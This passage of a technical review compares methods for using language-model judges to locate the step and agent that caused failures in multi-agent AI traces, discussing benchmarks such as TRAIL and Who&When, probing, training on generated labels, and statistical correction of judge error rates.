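TRAIL's annotators also rated each trace from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, adherence to instructions and quality of planning. The judge has to give the same four ratings and an overall score, which is their average in the prompt's examples. Deshpande and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the humans' overall scores and each model's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

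| Model | Location accuracy, GAIA (%) | Correlation, GAIA | Correlation, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4 | 0.738 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2 | 0.550 | 0.292 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| o1 | 4.0 | 0.450 | – |
| o3 | 53.5 | 0.449 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 0.411 | 0.153 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.3 | 0.338 | −0.273 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 0.134 | 0.264 |

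Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed most with the humans about the quality of each GAIA trace but found only a fifth of the error locations. o1 and o3 had almost identical correlations with the human ratings, but o3 found more than half of the locations and o1 only 4%. *AgentCompass* (2025), which judges a trace in several stages, shows the same pattern. Its location accuracy on GAIA was 65.7%, higher than any model in the table, and its correlation was 0.430.

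A judge can rate a trace from a general impression. On the dam trace, it could give low marks because 312 metres is an implausible difference, without identifying the step that caused the mistake. The human ratings are also only loosely related to the marked errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* reports 44 traces that annotators rated 3.5 or higher overall despite marking errors in them, including three with a perfect 5. Some of the errors are trivial, such as a missing tag at the end of a plan.

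Ratings can be wrong even when their correlation is 1. A judge that rated every trace exactly one point too high would have this correlation, but would make the system look better than it is, which matters when the ratings are used to estimate failure rates.

The SWE-bench correlations deserve little weight. Llama 4 Maverick's −0.273 would mean that it tended to prefer the traces that humans rated lower, but with 31 traces the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.09, so there may be no relationship at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.817 is doubtful because Deshpande and colleagues also report its correlation with the humans on each of the four separate ratings, and all four are exactly 1.00. Perfect agreement on 31 traces is hard to believe, and suggests that the figures rest on very few traces or contain an error.

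### Judging each span separately

The main proposal in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* is to stop giving the judge the whole trace at once. The paper comes from Deepchecks, a vendor of evaluation tools, and tests the company's own framework, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

1. The judge rates every model call from 1 to 5 on how well it followed its instructions and how sound its reasoning was. It rates every tool call on whether the call did what it was meant to do, and also flags error messages. The prompt can include neighbouring spans as context.
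2. A span fails if any of its ratings is below a threshold.
3. The judge also rates each agent's run as a whole, for example on whether the agent followed its plan, repeated tool calls needlessly or gave a complete answer.
4. A further model call translates the failed ratings and the reasons for them into TRAIL's categories.

At step 4 of the dam trace, this judge would see the tool's "492 feet" and the searcher's "492" close together in a short text. The program keeps track of the position, as in the step-by-step procedure. But at step 5, the subtraction looks correct by itself.

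The ratings of whole agents are meant to catch errors that no single span reveals. In an example from the paper, an agent had to find two air-flow figures in a YouTube video but made them up. The annotators had marked four errors in the trace. The span ratings caught a malformed tool call and the invented figures, while the agent ratings caught the invented figures, irrelevant searches and repeated calls.

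The table compares the framework with the strongest published results and with newer models that read the whole trace in one prompt. Accuracies are in percent.

| Judge | GAIA: F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span by span, GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 82.3 | 61.6 | 0.70 | 86.0 | 63.8 |
| One prompt, GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
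| One prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | 33.6 | 10.6 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 25.9 | 8.7 | 0.33 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| *AgentCompass* | 0.31 | 65.7 | 23.9 | 0.23 | 25.0 | 5.1 |
| One prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.39 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 0.15 | 23.8 | 5.0 |

The largest gain the paper reports is in joint accuracy on SWE-bench, which rises 12.5-fold, from 5.1% with *AgentCompass* to 63.8%. The paper concludes from the two GPT-5.4 rows that the evaluation method, not the model's ability, is the bottleneck.

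The size of the gain depends on how the team calculated accuracy. If it used its own definition, the share of flags that are correct, then 86% on SWE-bench is remarkable, because only 19% of the spans there contain an error. If it used TRAIL's official program, which measures recall, a framework that flags many spans could score 86% despite many false alarms. Such a framework would also benefit from the annotators' inconsistency, because flagging both the tool call and the model call in an exchange would match whichever one they had marked. The team says it followed TRAIL's reporting protocol, which suggests it used the official program, but it does not report how many spans the framework flagged.

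Category F1 is safer evidence because false alarms lower it. On this measure, the framework beats the best other judge by 26% on GAIA and 38% on SWE-bench. It also reached an F1 of 0.58 on context handling failures, which the 2025 models almost never found. F1 still needs a baseline, though, because a program that always reports a category has an F1 of 0.67 if that category occurs in half of the traces.

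### Searching the trace

Sanayei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, published new TRAIL results in October 2026. Their judge, Sauron, decides for each of TRAIL's categories whether the trace is free of that error. It searches the log with queries that return short extracts, so it doesn't read the log from start to finish either. It then proposes claims that cite particular spans. A separate model call checks many of these claims against the cited text alone, and an automatic check covers simple facts, such as whether a tool was called. Only spans cited in confirmed claims count as error locations.

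They compared Sauron with TRAIL's original prompt and with Gandalf, another judge that can open files, using two OpenAI models. Before scoring, they converted all the judges' error locations to a common convention, which places reasoning and planning errors on the model call and system errors on the tool call, so the scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025. Accuracies are again in percent, and the cost is for a full run.

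| Judge | Model | GAIA: F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.53 | 73 | 44 | 0.68 | 43 | 10 | $841 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 53 | 25 | 0.61 | 24 | 6 | $441 |
| TRAIL's prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 55 | 22 | 0.47 | 21 | 4 | $405 |
| Sauron | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.51 | 77 | 40 | 0.68 | 57 | 7 | $202 |
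| Gandalf | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.37 | 45 | 15 | 0.54 | 20 | 6 | $67 |
| TRAIL's prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.38 | 48 | 16 | 0.46 | 17 | 5 | $78 |

With TRAIL's prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol located errors about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in May 2025, scoring 55% against 54.6% on GAIA and 21% against 23.8% on SWE-bench. Its category F1 on SWE-bench was about three times as high. Newer models therefore seem to be much better at recognising what kinds of error a trace contains, but hardly better at locating them when they read the trace in one pass. Sanayei and colleagues count a run that returns nothing as an empty list, so traces that were too long may have lowered the newer model's scores.

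With the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron's location accuracy was 18 points higher than that of TRAIL's prompt on GAIA and 22 points higher on SWE-bench. This supports Deepchecks' view that the procedure matters, but the gains are 1.3-fold and twofold, smaller than the 2.8-fold and 12-fold gains Deepchecks reports. Sauron also costs more, at about $5.70 a trace compared with about $2.70 for TRAIL's prompt. Bounded searches save little on this task because ruling out a category can mean going through the whole log. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron costs about $1.40 a trace and still beats both other judges running on Sol.

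The two methods differ most on SWE-bench, where Sauron's joint accuracy is 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol and Deepchecks reports 63.8% with the older GPT-5.4. Their category F1 scores are nearly the same, 0.68 and 0.70, so the two judges are about equally good at recognising which kinds of error occur. The sixfold difference in joint accuracy is therefore more likely to come from the scoring, or from one judge flagging many more spans, than from one judge being better at finding errors. Neither paper reports how many spans its judge flagged, which would help to settle the question.

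## Experiments on why step-level accuracy is low and what raises it

With plain prompts, recent models find the decisive step in about half of the short Who&When logs and at most two fifths of the Magentic-One logs. Researchers have tested four explanations. The log may leave out information the judge needs. The judge may have had too little training on failures whose cause is known. It may encode the right step internally but give a different one in its answer. Or it may read every relevant message and still fail to connect an early mistake with a symptom many steps later.

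### Logs that leave out the agents' inputs

A Who&When log contains what each agent wrote but not what it had read before writing, so identical logs can have different correct labels. In the dam trace, suppose the coder's role prompt tells it to check units, and the system shows it the page that lists Bellmere in feet. The coder then missed a mistake it was supposed to catch. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, which takes each agent's role into account, the decisive step moves from step 4 to step 5. If the coder received only the number 492, the decisive step is still step 4, even though the agents' outputs are the same.

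To measure how much this missing context matters, Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant using a small program that forwards each request from an agent system to its language model unchanged and stores it with the reply. Each step in a trace therefore includes the full text the agent received, the text it produced and the results of any tool calls. The traces also include metadata such as the agents' prompts and tools and the system's code. Of the 220 failures, 85 come from Captain-Agent, the system that assembled the teams in the short Who&When logs, and 91 from Magentic-One. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent for fixing software bugs, whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

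The team then tested the same judge on the same traces with parts of the record removed. The judge was GPT-4o, working as an agent that could open individual steps, and it was given the correct answer to each task. It found the decisive step in 30% of the traces with the full record, 23% without the metadata, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without either. Agent-level accuracy fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. When GPT-4o read the whole trace in one prompt, its step-level accuracy fell similarly, from 28% to 16%.

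Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement in step-level accuracy. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 67 correct traces instead of 37. Missing information therefore explains part of the low accuracy, but a judge that saw everything still missed the decisive step in seven traces out of ten.

Missing step numbers may also explain part of the 13 points. The team lists each step's number among its input fields and does not specify whether the outputs-only traces kept it. If the numbers were removed with the inputs, GPT-4o had to count messages again, which had greatly reduced its accuracy in the original Who&When tests. For the same reason, the similarity between the outputs-only scores on TraceElephant and those original scores gives little support to the team's explanation, though the team cites it as evidence.

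TraceElephant also includes the running systems, so a judge can test its diagnoses. In the "dynamic" method, the judge proposes up to three candidate steps and describes what each should have produced. A program re-runs the system up to the candidate step, changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the error, and checks whether the next three steps go as expected. It checks only three steps because many failures stem from the system's design, and a run may fail later even after a good correction.

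This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge knew the correct answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it didn't. The first gain is six more traces out of 220. Three steps would be enough to see the corrected unit reach the answer in the dam trace, but the effect of an early correction in a long Magentic-One run may take much longer to show.

### Training a judge on failures with known causes

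Experts need nearly half an hour to label one Who&When log, so there are too few labelled failures to train a judge on. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated labels automatically in two ways, both of which involve re-running the system.

The replay procedure starts from a failed run:

1. Give an analyser model, DeepSeek-R1, the log, any error messages and the correct answer.
2. Starting at the first step, have the analyser propose a corrected action that changes as little as possible and doesn't reveal the solution.
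3. Re-run the system from that step with the corrected action.
4. If the run now succeeds, label that step as decisive and stop. Otherwise, restore the original action and try the next step.

Fault injection starts from a successful run:

1. Pick a step at random.
2. Have DeepSeek-R1 corrupt the action at that step.
3. Re-run the system from there.
4. If the run now fails, label the corrupted step as decisive. If the system recovers, try another step.

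The team applied these procedures to runs from programming, mathematics and general research tasks and obtained 2,476 labelled failures, but did not report how many came from each procedure.

Replay runs the counterfactual that defines the decisive step, which human annotators could only imagine. But it can identify a step that contains no mistake as decisive, because it tries to improve every step in order. In the dam trace, the analyser could change step 1 so that the planner asks for both heights in metres. The run would then succeed, and replay would identify step 1 as decisive even though the planner's original plan was sensible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' formula for Who&When applies only to mistaken actions, so it would still give step 4.

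Luck can also produce labels that are too early. Suppose that a re-run succeeds by chance with probability q, whatever the analyser changes. If the true decisive step is number d, the search stops too early with probability

1 − (1 − q)^(d − 1)

With a 5% chance of a lucky success and a decisive step at step 10, this is 37%. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so replay may not identify the same culprit consistently.

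The published prompts for programming tasks also differ from the procedures described in the paper. The analyser is instructed to name the critical mistake itself and suggest a fix, and for fault injection the model is instructed to identify the most critical step to attack. If the team used the prompts as published, the replay labels did not always mark the earliest step where a fix would have worked, and the faults were not injected at random positions.

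The team then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. For each log, the model produces eight answers, each naming an agent and a step, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. An answer in the wrong format scores zero. Otherwise, half of the score depends on the agent, which is either right or wrong, and half on the distance between the predicted step t̂ and the labelled step t*:

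r = exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2)

This gives 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a miss by one step, 0.14 for two and 0.01 for three. If the label in the dam trace is the searcher at step 4, naming the searcher at step 3 scores 0.80 overall and naming the coder at step 5 scores 0.30. The model gets some credit for near misses, although the final evaluation counts only exact matches.

On the short Who&When logs, training raised step-level accuracy from 4.0% to 42.9% with the correct answer shown and from 5.6% to 37.3% without it. On the Magentic-One logs, accuracy rose from 1.7% with the answer and 3.5% without it to 20.7% in both settings. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest step-level accuracy of the larger models tested, scored 17.2% and 19.0% on the 58 Magentic-One logs, two logs and one log fewer than the trained model. On the short logs without the answer, it scored 38.8%, slightly better than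 the trained model.

These are large gains for a small model, but better diagnosis may not account for all of them. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored well below the 12% that random guessing achieves on the short logs, which suggests that it often miscounted steps or answered in the wrong format. Training also teaches a model to avoid those errors. The training data includes questions from GAIA, the benchmark used for many of the Who&When logs. The team says that the model had not seen the Who&When runs before, but does not report whether it had seen the questions.

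When shown the answer, the trained model found the exact step in 18.9% of programming runs, 57.6% of mathematics runs and 36.2% of general tasks, all held-out failures from the team's own data. Accuracy was lowest on programming, even though programming supplied more than half of the labelled failures. Generating labels automatically therefore doesn't guarantee that the faults will be easy to find.

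#### What an injected fault can show

When researchers inject a fault into a successful run, they know what they changed. Annotators don't have to agree on who was to blame, so an ambiguous label can't explain why a judge missed the fault. Injection is therefore useful for measuring how detection depends on the length of a log or the position of a fault. A single failed re-run doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, though, because the system might have failed that time anyway.

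Injected faults are much less informative about natural failures, for three reasons. They come from tasks that the system had just solved, while natural failures are more common on tasks it finds hard. Each run also has one deliberate error, whereas a natural failure may combine several mistakes, as in the dam trace, which has two. Finally, injected errors tend to be visible actions. For example, *AgenTracer*'s prompt suggests making a function return nothing instead of its result. Many natural failures are omissions, such as the coder not asking which unit it had received.

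The wording may also reveal an injected fault, as it did in Xu and Gao's test. Because the researchers or their model choose where to put the faults, the data cannot be used to estimate how often natural failures begin with a planner or a searcher.

The improvement on Who&When shows that training on the generated labels also helps on natural failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not train separate models on the replayed and the injected failures, so the improvement could come from either set of labels or both.

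They also tested whether the trained model's diagnoses help a system improve. After a failed run, they gave the model's written reasoning to the agent system before its next attempt, for three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 points, depending on the system and task. Feedback from CRITIC, an established self-correction method that used GPT-4.1, lowered one system's accuracy on GAIA by 5.5 points by the third round. These results favour the trained model, but feedback can be useful even if it blames the wrong step.

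A judge can also learn from the verdicts of other judges. In Xia and colleagues' method, a judge proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and several evaluator models review the proposal and vote on it, with votes weighted by stated confidence. The judge is then fine-tuned on the proposals, reviews and vote outcomes. They report that neither the judge's first proposal nor the vote was accurate enough to use directly, and that the gains came only after fine-tuning. Such training can make a judge more consistent, but when the true causes of the failures aren't known, it may also teach the judge mistakes that the evaluators share.

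### Information that small models encode but do not report

A model's internal activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations without changing the model.

The model reads a Who&When log once. At the last token of every step, the researchers record the activations, a long list of numbers x. They do this at two points in each layer and train a separate probe at each point. After rescaling x to x̂, so that every number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training logs, the probe computes a score:

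s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that labelled decisive steps score high and other steps score low. Each log has only one decisive step, so training penalises a mistake on that step more heavily, about eight times as much on a nine-step log. For a new log, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score. The model reads from left to right, so the activations at step 4 of the dam trace cannot reflect the subtraction at step 5, and the probe must detect something suspicious about the missing unit before its effect appears.

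On the short logs, the probe for Qwen 7B found the decisive step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 11% to 14% for three ways of prompting the same model. On Magentic-One, it found the step in 28.6% of cases, compared with at most 7.1% for prompting. Across the seven models, probe accuracy ranged from 36.5% to 47.6% on the short logs and from 17.9% to 28.6% on Magentic-One. With probes, these small models come close to the accuracy range of GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 under plain prompting.

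Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The probes do show that the activations contain usable information about the decisive step, but the comparison also favours the probes in several ways:

- A probe learns from labelled logs, and a prompted model gets none. The test sets appear to contain half of each part of Who&When, so the probe probably trained on the other half. It could learn regularities of the dataset, such as the tendency of decisive errors to come early.
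- A probe can't miscount steps or answer in the wrong format, both of which are common problems for small models.
- The team tested probes at two points in every layer, which makes 56 for Qwen 7B. It does not report which one produced the published score, or whether it made the choice without looking at the test logs. Picking the best of 56 on the test logs would inflate the score.

Zheng and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on the text alone, which would be a useful control. If it did as well as the probe, the information would be in the wording of the steps, and the probe's accuracy would not show what the model had worked out.

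The samples are also small. The 47.6% is 30 of 63 short logs (95% interval about 36% to 60%), and the 28.6% is 8 of 28 Magentic-One logs (about 15% to 47%). Even the lower end of the first interval is well above the prompted scores, so the gap on the short logs is probably real.

The team then tried an intervention they call "grafting" to make the models use this information. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from.

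1. **Find locator heads.** When the model is about to answer, each head spreads its attention over the log. A head's "vote" is the step that receives the most attention. The team keeps up to five heads whose votes most often match the labelled step on the training logs.
2. **Find writer heads.** These are the heads that contribute most to the step number the model actually outputs, whether or not that number is right. The team again keeps up to five.
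3. **Connect them.** On a new log, the locator heads vote, and the program adjusts the writer heads' activations to make the winning step number more likely in the output.

On the dam trace, the model might be about to answer "5" while most locator heads attend to step 4. Grafting would then push the output towards "4". Grafting requires no label for the new log, but the team needs labelled logs beforehand to find the locator heads.

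Grafting raised Qwen 7B's step-level accuracy to 30.2% on the short logs and to 10.7% on Magentic-One, where the gain is one log. Other models did better, and Qwen 0.5B, the smallest, reached 38.1% and 28.6%. (Some prompting scores in the paper's text differ from those in its results table, and the figures here follow the table.) The researchers see the gains as evidence that the models can use the information they encode. But the program could report the locators' vote directly, and without a comparison with that simpler method, it is unclear what rewriting the model's output adds.

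Zheng and colleagues prompted but did not probe the commercial models, whose activations are not public. Those models may also encode more than their answers show, but their prompted scores on the short logs, 43% to 52%, are already as high as the best probe scores on small models. The gap between probe and prompted scores could be specific to small models that are bad at turning what they encode into an answer.

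### Tracing an error through the log

Errors are hardest to find when their consequences appear late. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One traces, Chen and colleagues found that the judge identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until a search fails much later. Several teams therefore have the judge work out how the steps depend on each other before it assigns blame.

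#### Modelling how an error spreads

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call their method EMFA. It uses GPT-4o and does not need the correct answer. On the six-step dam trace, it would work roughly like this:

1. From the question alone, the judge derives what a correct answer must satisfy, such as being a difference in metres. It then finds the step where the failure becomes visible, step 6.
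2. It records which steps used information from which earlier steps. Step 5 used the heights from steps 3 and 4, and step 6 used the result of step 5.
3. It traces these links backwards from step 6 and drops everything that did not feed into the answer. The visit to the wrong page at step 2 disappears, because no later step used it.
4. It goes forward through the remaining steps and marks where each error arises, spreads, changes or gets corrected. The missing unit arises at step 4, step 5 carries it on, and step 6 exposes it.
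5. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
6. It selects up to two suspects from the spreading errors and two from the loops. For each, it considers whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, and then chooses one.

The model makes the counterfactual check in the last step by judgment, without re-running anything, as the human annotators of Who&When did. The prompts also contain rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out.

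EMFA found the decisive step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs. To see how much the tracing contributes, Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the suspects directly from the log and kept the final check the same. Accuracy fell to 29.4% and 19.0%. With tracing, the same model found the decisive step in 26 more short logs and 8 more Magentic-One logs.

The other variants are harder to interpret. Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on the short logs from 50.0% to 33.3%, but changed it by only one log on Magentic-One. I would expect the opposite, because long runs have far more room for loops than logs of at most ten steps. This is probably because removing a search also halves the maximum number of suspects, from four to two. The extra suspects may have helped on the short logs whether or not the agents were looping.

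EMFA also did worse with three newer open models than with GPT-4o. On the short logs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7 all scored about 40%, and on Magentic-One they scored between 24.6% and 29.3%. The prompts may suit GPT-4o unusually well. The main paper also describes no separate set of logs for developing EMFA's rules. If the team refined them on Who&When cases, the rules may reflect the habits of that dataset's annotators.

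#### Testing corrections along a dependency graph

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph of dependencies but then simulates corrections. The judge first lists suspicious steps, including minor ones that the system could have recovered from. It draws a link from step p to step q only if p came earlier, q would not have happened without p, and p was enough to make q plausible. It then uses the graph, the log and the correct answer to name a first suspect.

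A smaller model, Qwen-Coder-30B, then checks the suspect's neighbours in the graph. It writes a corrected version of the whole log and, for each step i, combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after it. It predicts the final answer of this mixed log, and the program measures how similar that answer is to the correct one, S(i). The value of correcting step i is the additional improvement:

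ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The program starts from the first suspect and repeatedly moves forwards or backwards along the links to the neighbour with the largest positive ΔS, until no neighbour improves the answer. The smaller model then chooses the decisive step from those collected on the way.

In the dam trace, correcting step 4 to "150 metres" should change the predicted answer from 312 to 30 and so give step 4 a high ΔS. But the original step 5 still subtracts 180 from 492, so the model has to ignore the later steps to predict 30. The similarity measure also works poorly on short answers, because it compares numerical representations of text, and a wrong number can look similar to the right one.

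Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a failed run on a question about the programming language Unlambda, in which the system had to name a missing character and answered "k" instead of a backtick. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. Using the graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge first chose step 9, then switched to step 12, the labelled step, after the simulated corrections. GPT-5 chose step 12 from the graph straight away. A language model also draws the graph, and the graph's quality varies. For the Magentic-One logs, one model drew an average of 46 links per log and another drew 69.

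Averaged over six judge models, DCFA found the decisive step in 44.8% of the short logs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs. The best competing method, ECHO, which also analyses the log in stages but does not build this kind of graph, reached 32.3% and 16.7%. The 8.27-point improvement in the abstract is the average of the gains on the two sets of logs.

Most of the gain over ECHO comes from DCFA's graph. Averaged over the two parts, DCFA without the simulated corrections reached 30.1% accuracy, against 24.5% for ECHO, at about the same cost. The corrections added 2.7 points but increased the running time from about 32 to 300 seconds per log. DCFA needs the correct answer at several stages, so a team cannot use it as described on a live system without an answer key.

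### Which gains are like for like

The table shows the main results beside the most direct comparison each team published. "Short" and "Magentic-One" are the two parts of Who&When. The last two columns give step-level accuracy in percent.

| Method | Judge model | Dataset and subset | Answer shown | Compared with | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, full record | GPT-4o | TraceElephant, all | Yes | Same judge, outputs only | 17 | 30 |
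| Chen and colleagues, re-running suspects | GPT-4o | TraceElephant, all | Yes | Same judge, no re-runs | 30.3 | 33.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, re-running suspects | GPT-4o | TraceElephant, all | No | Same judge, no re-runs | 26.1 | 27.6 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, training | Qwen3-8B | Who&When, short | Yes | Untrained model | 4.0 | 42.9 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, training | Qwen3-8B | Who&When, short | No | Untrained model | 5.6 | 37.3 |
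| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, training | Qwen3-8B | Who&When, Magentic-One | Yes | Untrained model | 1.7 | 20.7 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, training | Qwen3-8B | Who&When, Magentic-One | No | Untrained model | 3.5 | 20.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, probe | Qwen 7B | Who&When, short | Not stated | Best of three prompts | 14.3 | 47.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, probe | Qwen 7B | Who&When, Magentic-One | Not stated | Best of three prompts | 7.1 | 28.6 |
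| Zheng and colleagues, grafting | Qwen 7B | Who&When, short | Not stated | Best of three prompts | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, grafting | Qwen 7B | Who&When, Magentic-One | Not stated | Best of three prompts | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Liao and colleagues, EMFA | GPT-4o | Who&When, short | No | Same judge, no tracing | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| Liao and colleagues, EMFA | GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One | No | Same judge, no tracing | 19.0 | 32.8 |
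| Wang and colleagues, DCFA | GPT-5 | Who&When, short | Yes | Best other method | 31.8 | 47.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, DCFA | GPT-5 | Who&When, Magentic-One | Yes | Best other method | 15.5 | 24.1 |

The TraceElephant comparisons and the EMFA comparison are the closest to like for like, since the judge, the traces and access to the answer all stay the same. The rows for training, probing and grafting also use the same base model and logs on both sides, but only one side had labelled failures. For DCFA, the judge model is the same, but Wang and colleagues do not mention the correct answer when describing the other methods. If those methods worked without it, part of DCFA's lead comes from having the answer.

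Liao and colleagues' comparison with other published methods is less reliable than the one in the table. When a method had no complete public code, they used the higher of its published score and the score from their own attempt with GPT-4o. This favors the other methods, but the scores may come from different judge models. On Magentic-One, EMFA beat the next best method, CHIEF, which also uses a graph, by 3.5 points, or two logs.

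A simple prompt that numbers the steps is a strong baseline for all these methods. In Ma and colleagues' tests, which showed the models the answer, GPT-4o with numbered steps did about as well as the trained Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 with numbered steps and the annotators' guidance did almost as well as DCFA with GPT-5. Most of DCFA's advantage over its competitors may therefore disappear once their prompts number the steps.

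EMFA does better on this test. Naagarajan and Streif's GPT-4o judge, which had numbered steps but not the answer, scored close to EMFA's own baseline without tracing and far below the full EMFA method. EMFA is therefore the best evidence so far that tracing an error through the log helps, if the result holds on other data.

EMFA, DCFA, probing and grafting have so far been tested only on Who&When. With 58 Magentic-One logs, or 28 in the probing study, a few changed verdicts can reverse a ranking. Some of the labels are also doubtful, and repeatedly testing new ideas on the same 184 logs may produce methods that overfit them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their model on other failures, but generated these with the same procedures as the training data. Xia and colleagues used Who&When and a second benchmark, Aegis-Bench.

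Published scores are also difficult to reproduce. Wang and colleagues' own version of ECHO averages 16.7% on Magentic-One, while Liao and colleagues list ECHO at 26.8%. Chen and colleagues, working without runnable code, could not match the original results of four methods, including *AgenTracer* and ECHO, and left all four out of their evaluation. Their experiments therefore do not show whether tracing errors would help a judge that already has the complete record.

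## How labelling errors distort failure rates, and how to correct them

A team that needs only a failure rate can tolerate wrong labels if it knows how often the judge misses real failures and how often it reports false ones. The basic correction comes from epidemiologists, who have long had the same problem with screening tests.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let θ be the true prevalence of a failure category, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the true cases and a share 1 − Sp of the non-cases, so the rate it reports is

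p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The MAST judge has a pooled sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of about 0.97. For every 1,000 traces, the formula gives these counts:

| True rate | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 8 | 30 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 77 | 27 | 10.4% |
| 30% | 231 | 21 | 25.2% |

The judge makes the rare failure look almost four times as common as it is and the common one about a sixth less common. The common failure is really 30 times as frequent as the rare one but appears less than seven times as frequent. A developer who uses the observed rates to decide what to fix would spend too much time on rare problems.

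Misses and false alarms cancel when (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ) equals (1 − Se) × θ. For this judge, that happens at a true failure rate of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.23), or about 11.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the general result that a judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below this point and understates it when the true rate is above.

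Judging more traces reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, but it doesn't change the gap between p and θ. If the true rate is 1%, the usual 95% interval around the observed 3.7% runs from about 0% to 7.5% with 100 traces, which includes the true rate. With 1,642 traces, the size of MAST-Data, it runs from 2.8% to 4.7%, and with 100,000 from 3.6% to 3.9%, so both of these intervals exclude the true rate. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on 1,000 test items, the 95% interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled.

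All of these figures assume that the pooled error rates hold for every category, which nobody has shown. A pooled false-alarm rate of 3% could be an average of 0.5% for half of the categories and 5.5% for the rest. A failure with a true rate of 1% would then appear as 1.3% or 6.2%, depending on its category. Such differences can also make the observed rates rank the categories in the wrong order, which would not happen if every category had the same error rates.

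### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for p can be rearranged to recover the true rate. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and so

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen (1978) published this adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. For an observed rate of 25.2%, the adjustment gives (0.252 − 0.03) / 0.74 = 30%.

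The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how much the judge's answer depends on the truth. A judge with a J of 0 flags true cases and non-cases equally often, so its labels contain no information about the rate and the formula divides by zero. When J is small, the correction magnifies errors in the inputs.

The formula can also produce impossible results. Cemri and colleagues' judge flagged information withholding in 2 of 400 traces, or 0.5%, and the formula gives a corrected rate of −3.4%. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 3% should have flagged about 12 of these traces even if none contained the failure. Either the false-alarm rate for this category is well below 3%, or the pooled estimate is wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, treat such results as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

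Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a validation set, so the corrected rate has more uncertainty than the observed one. If n is the number of traces judged, m₁ the number of true cases in the validation set and m₀ the number of non-cases, the variance is approximately

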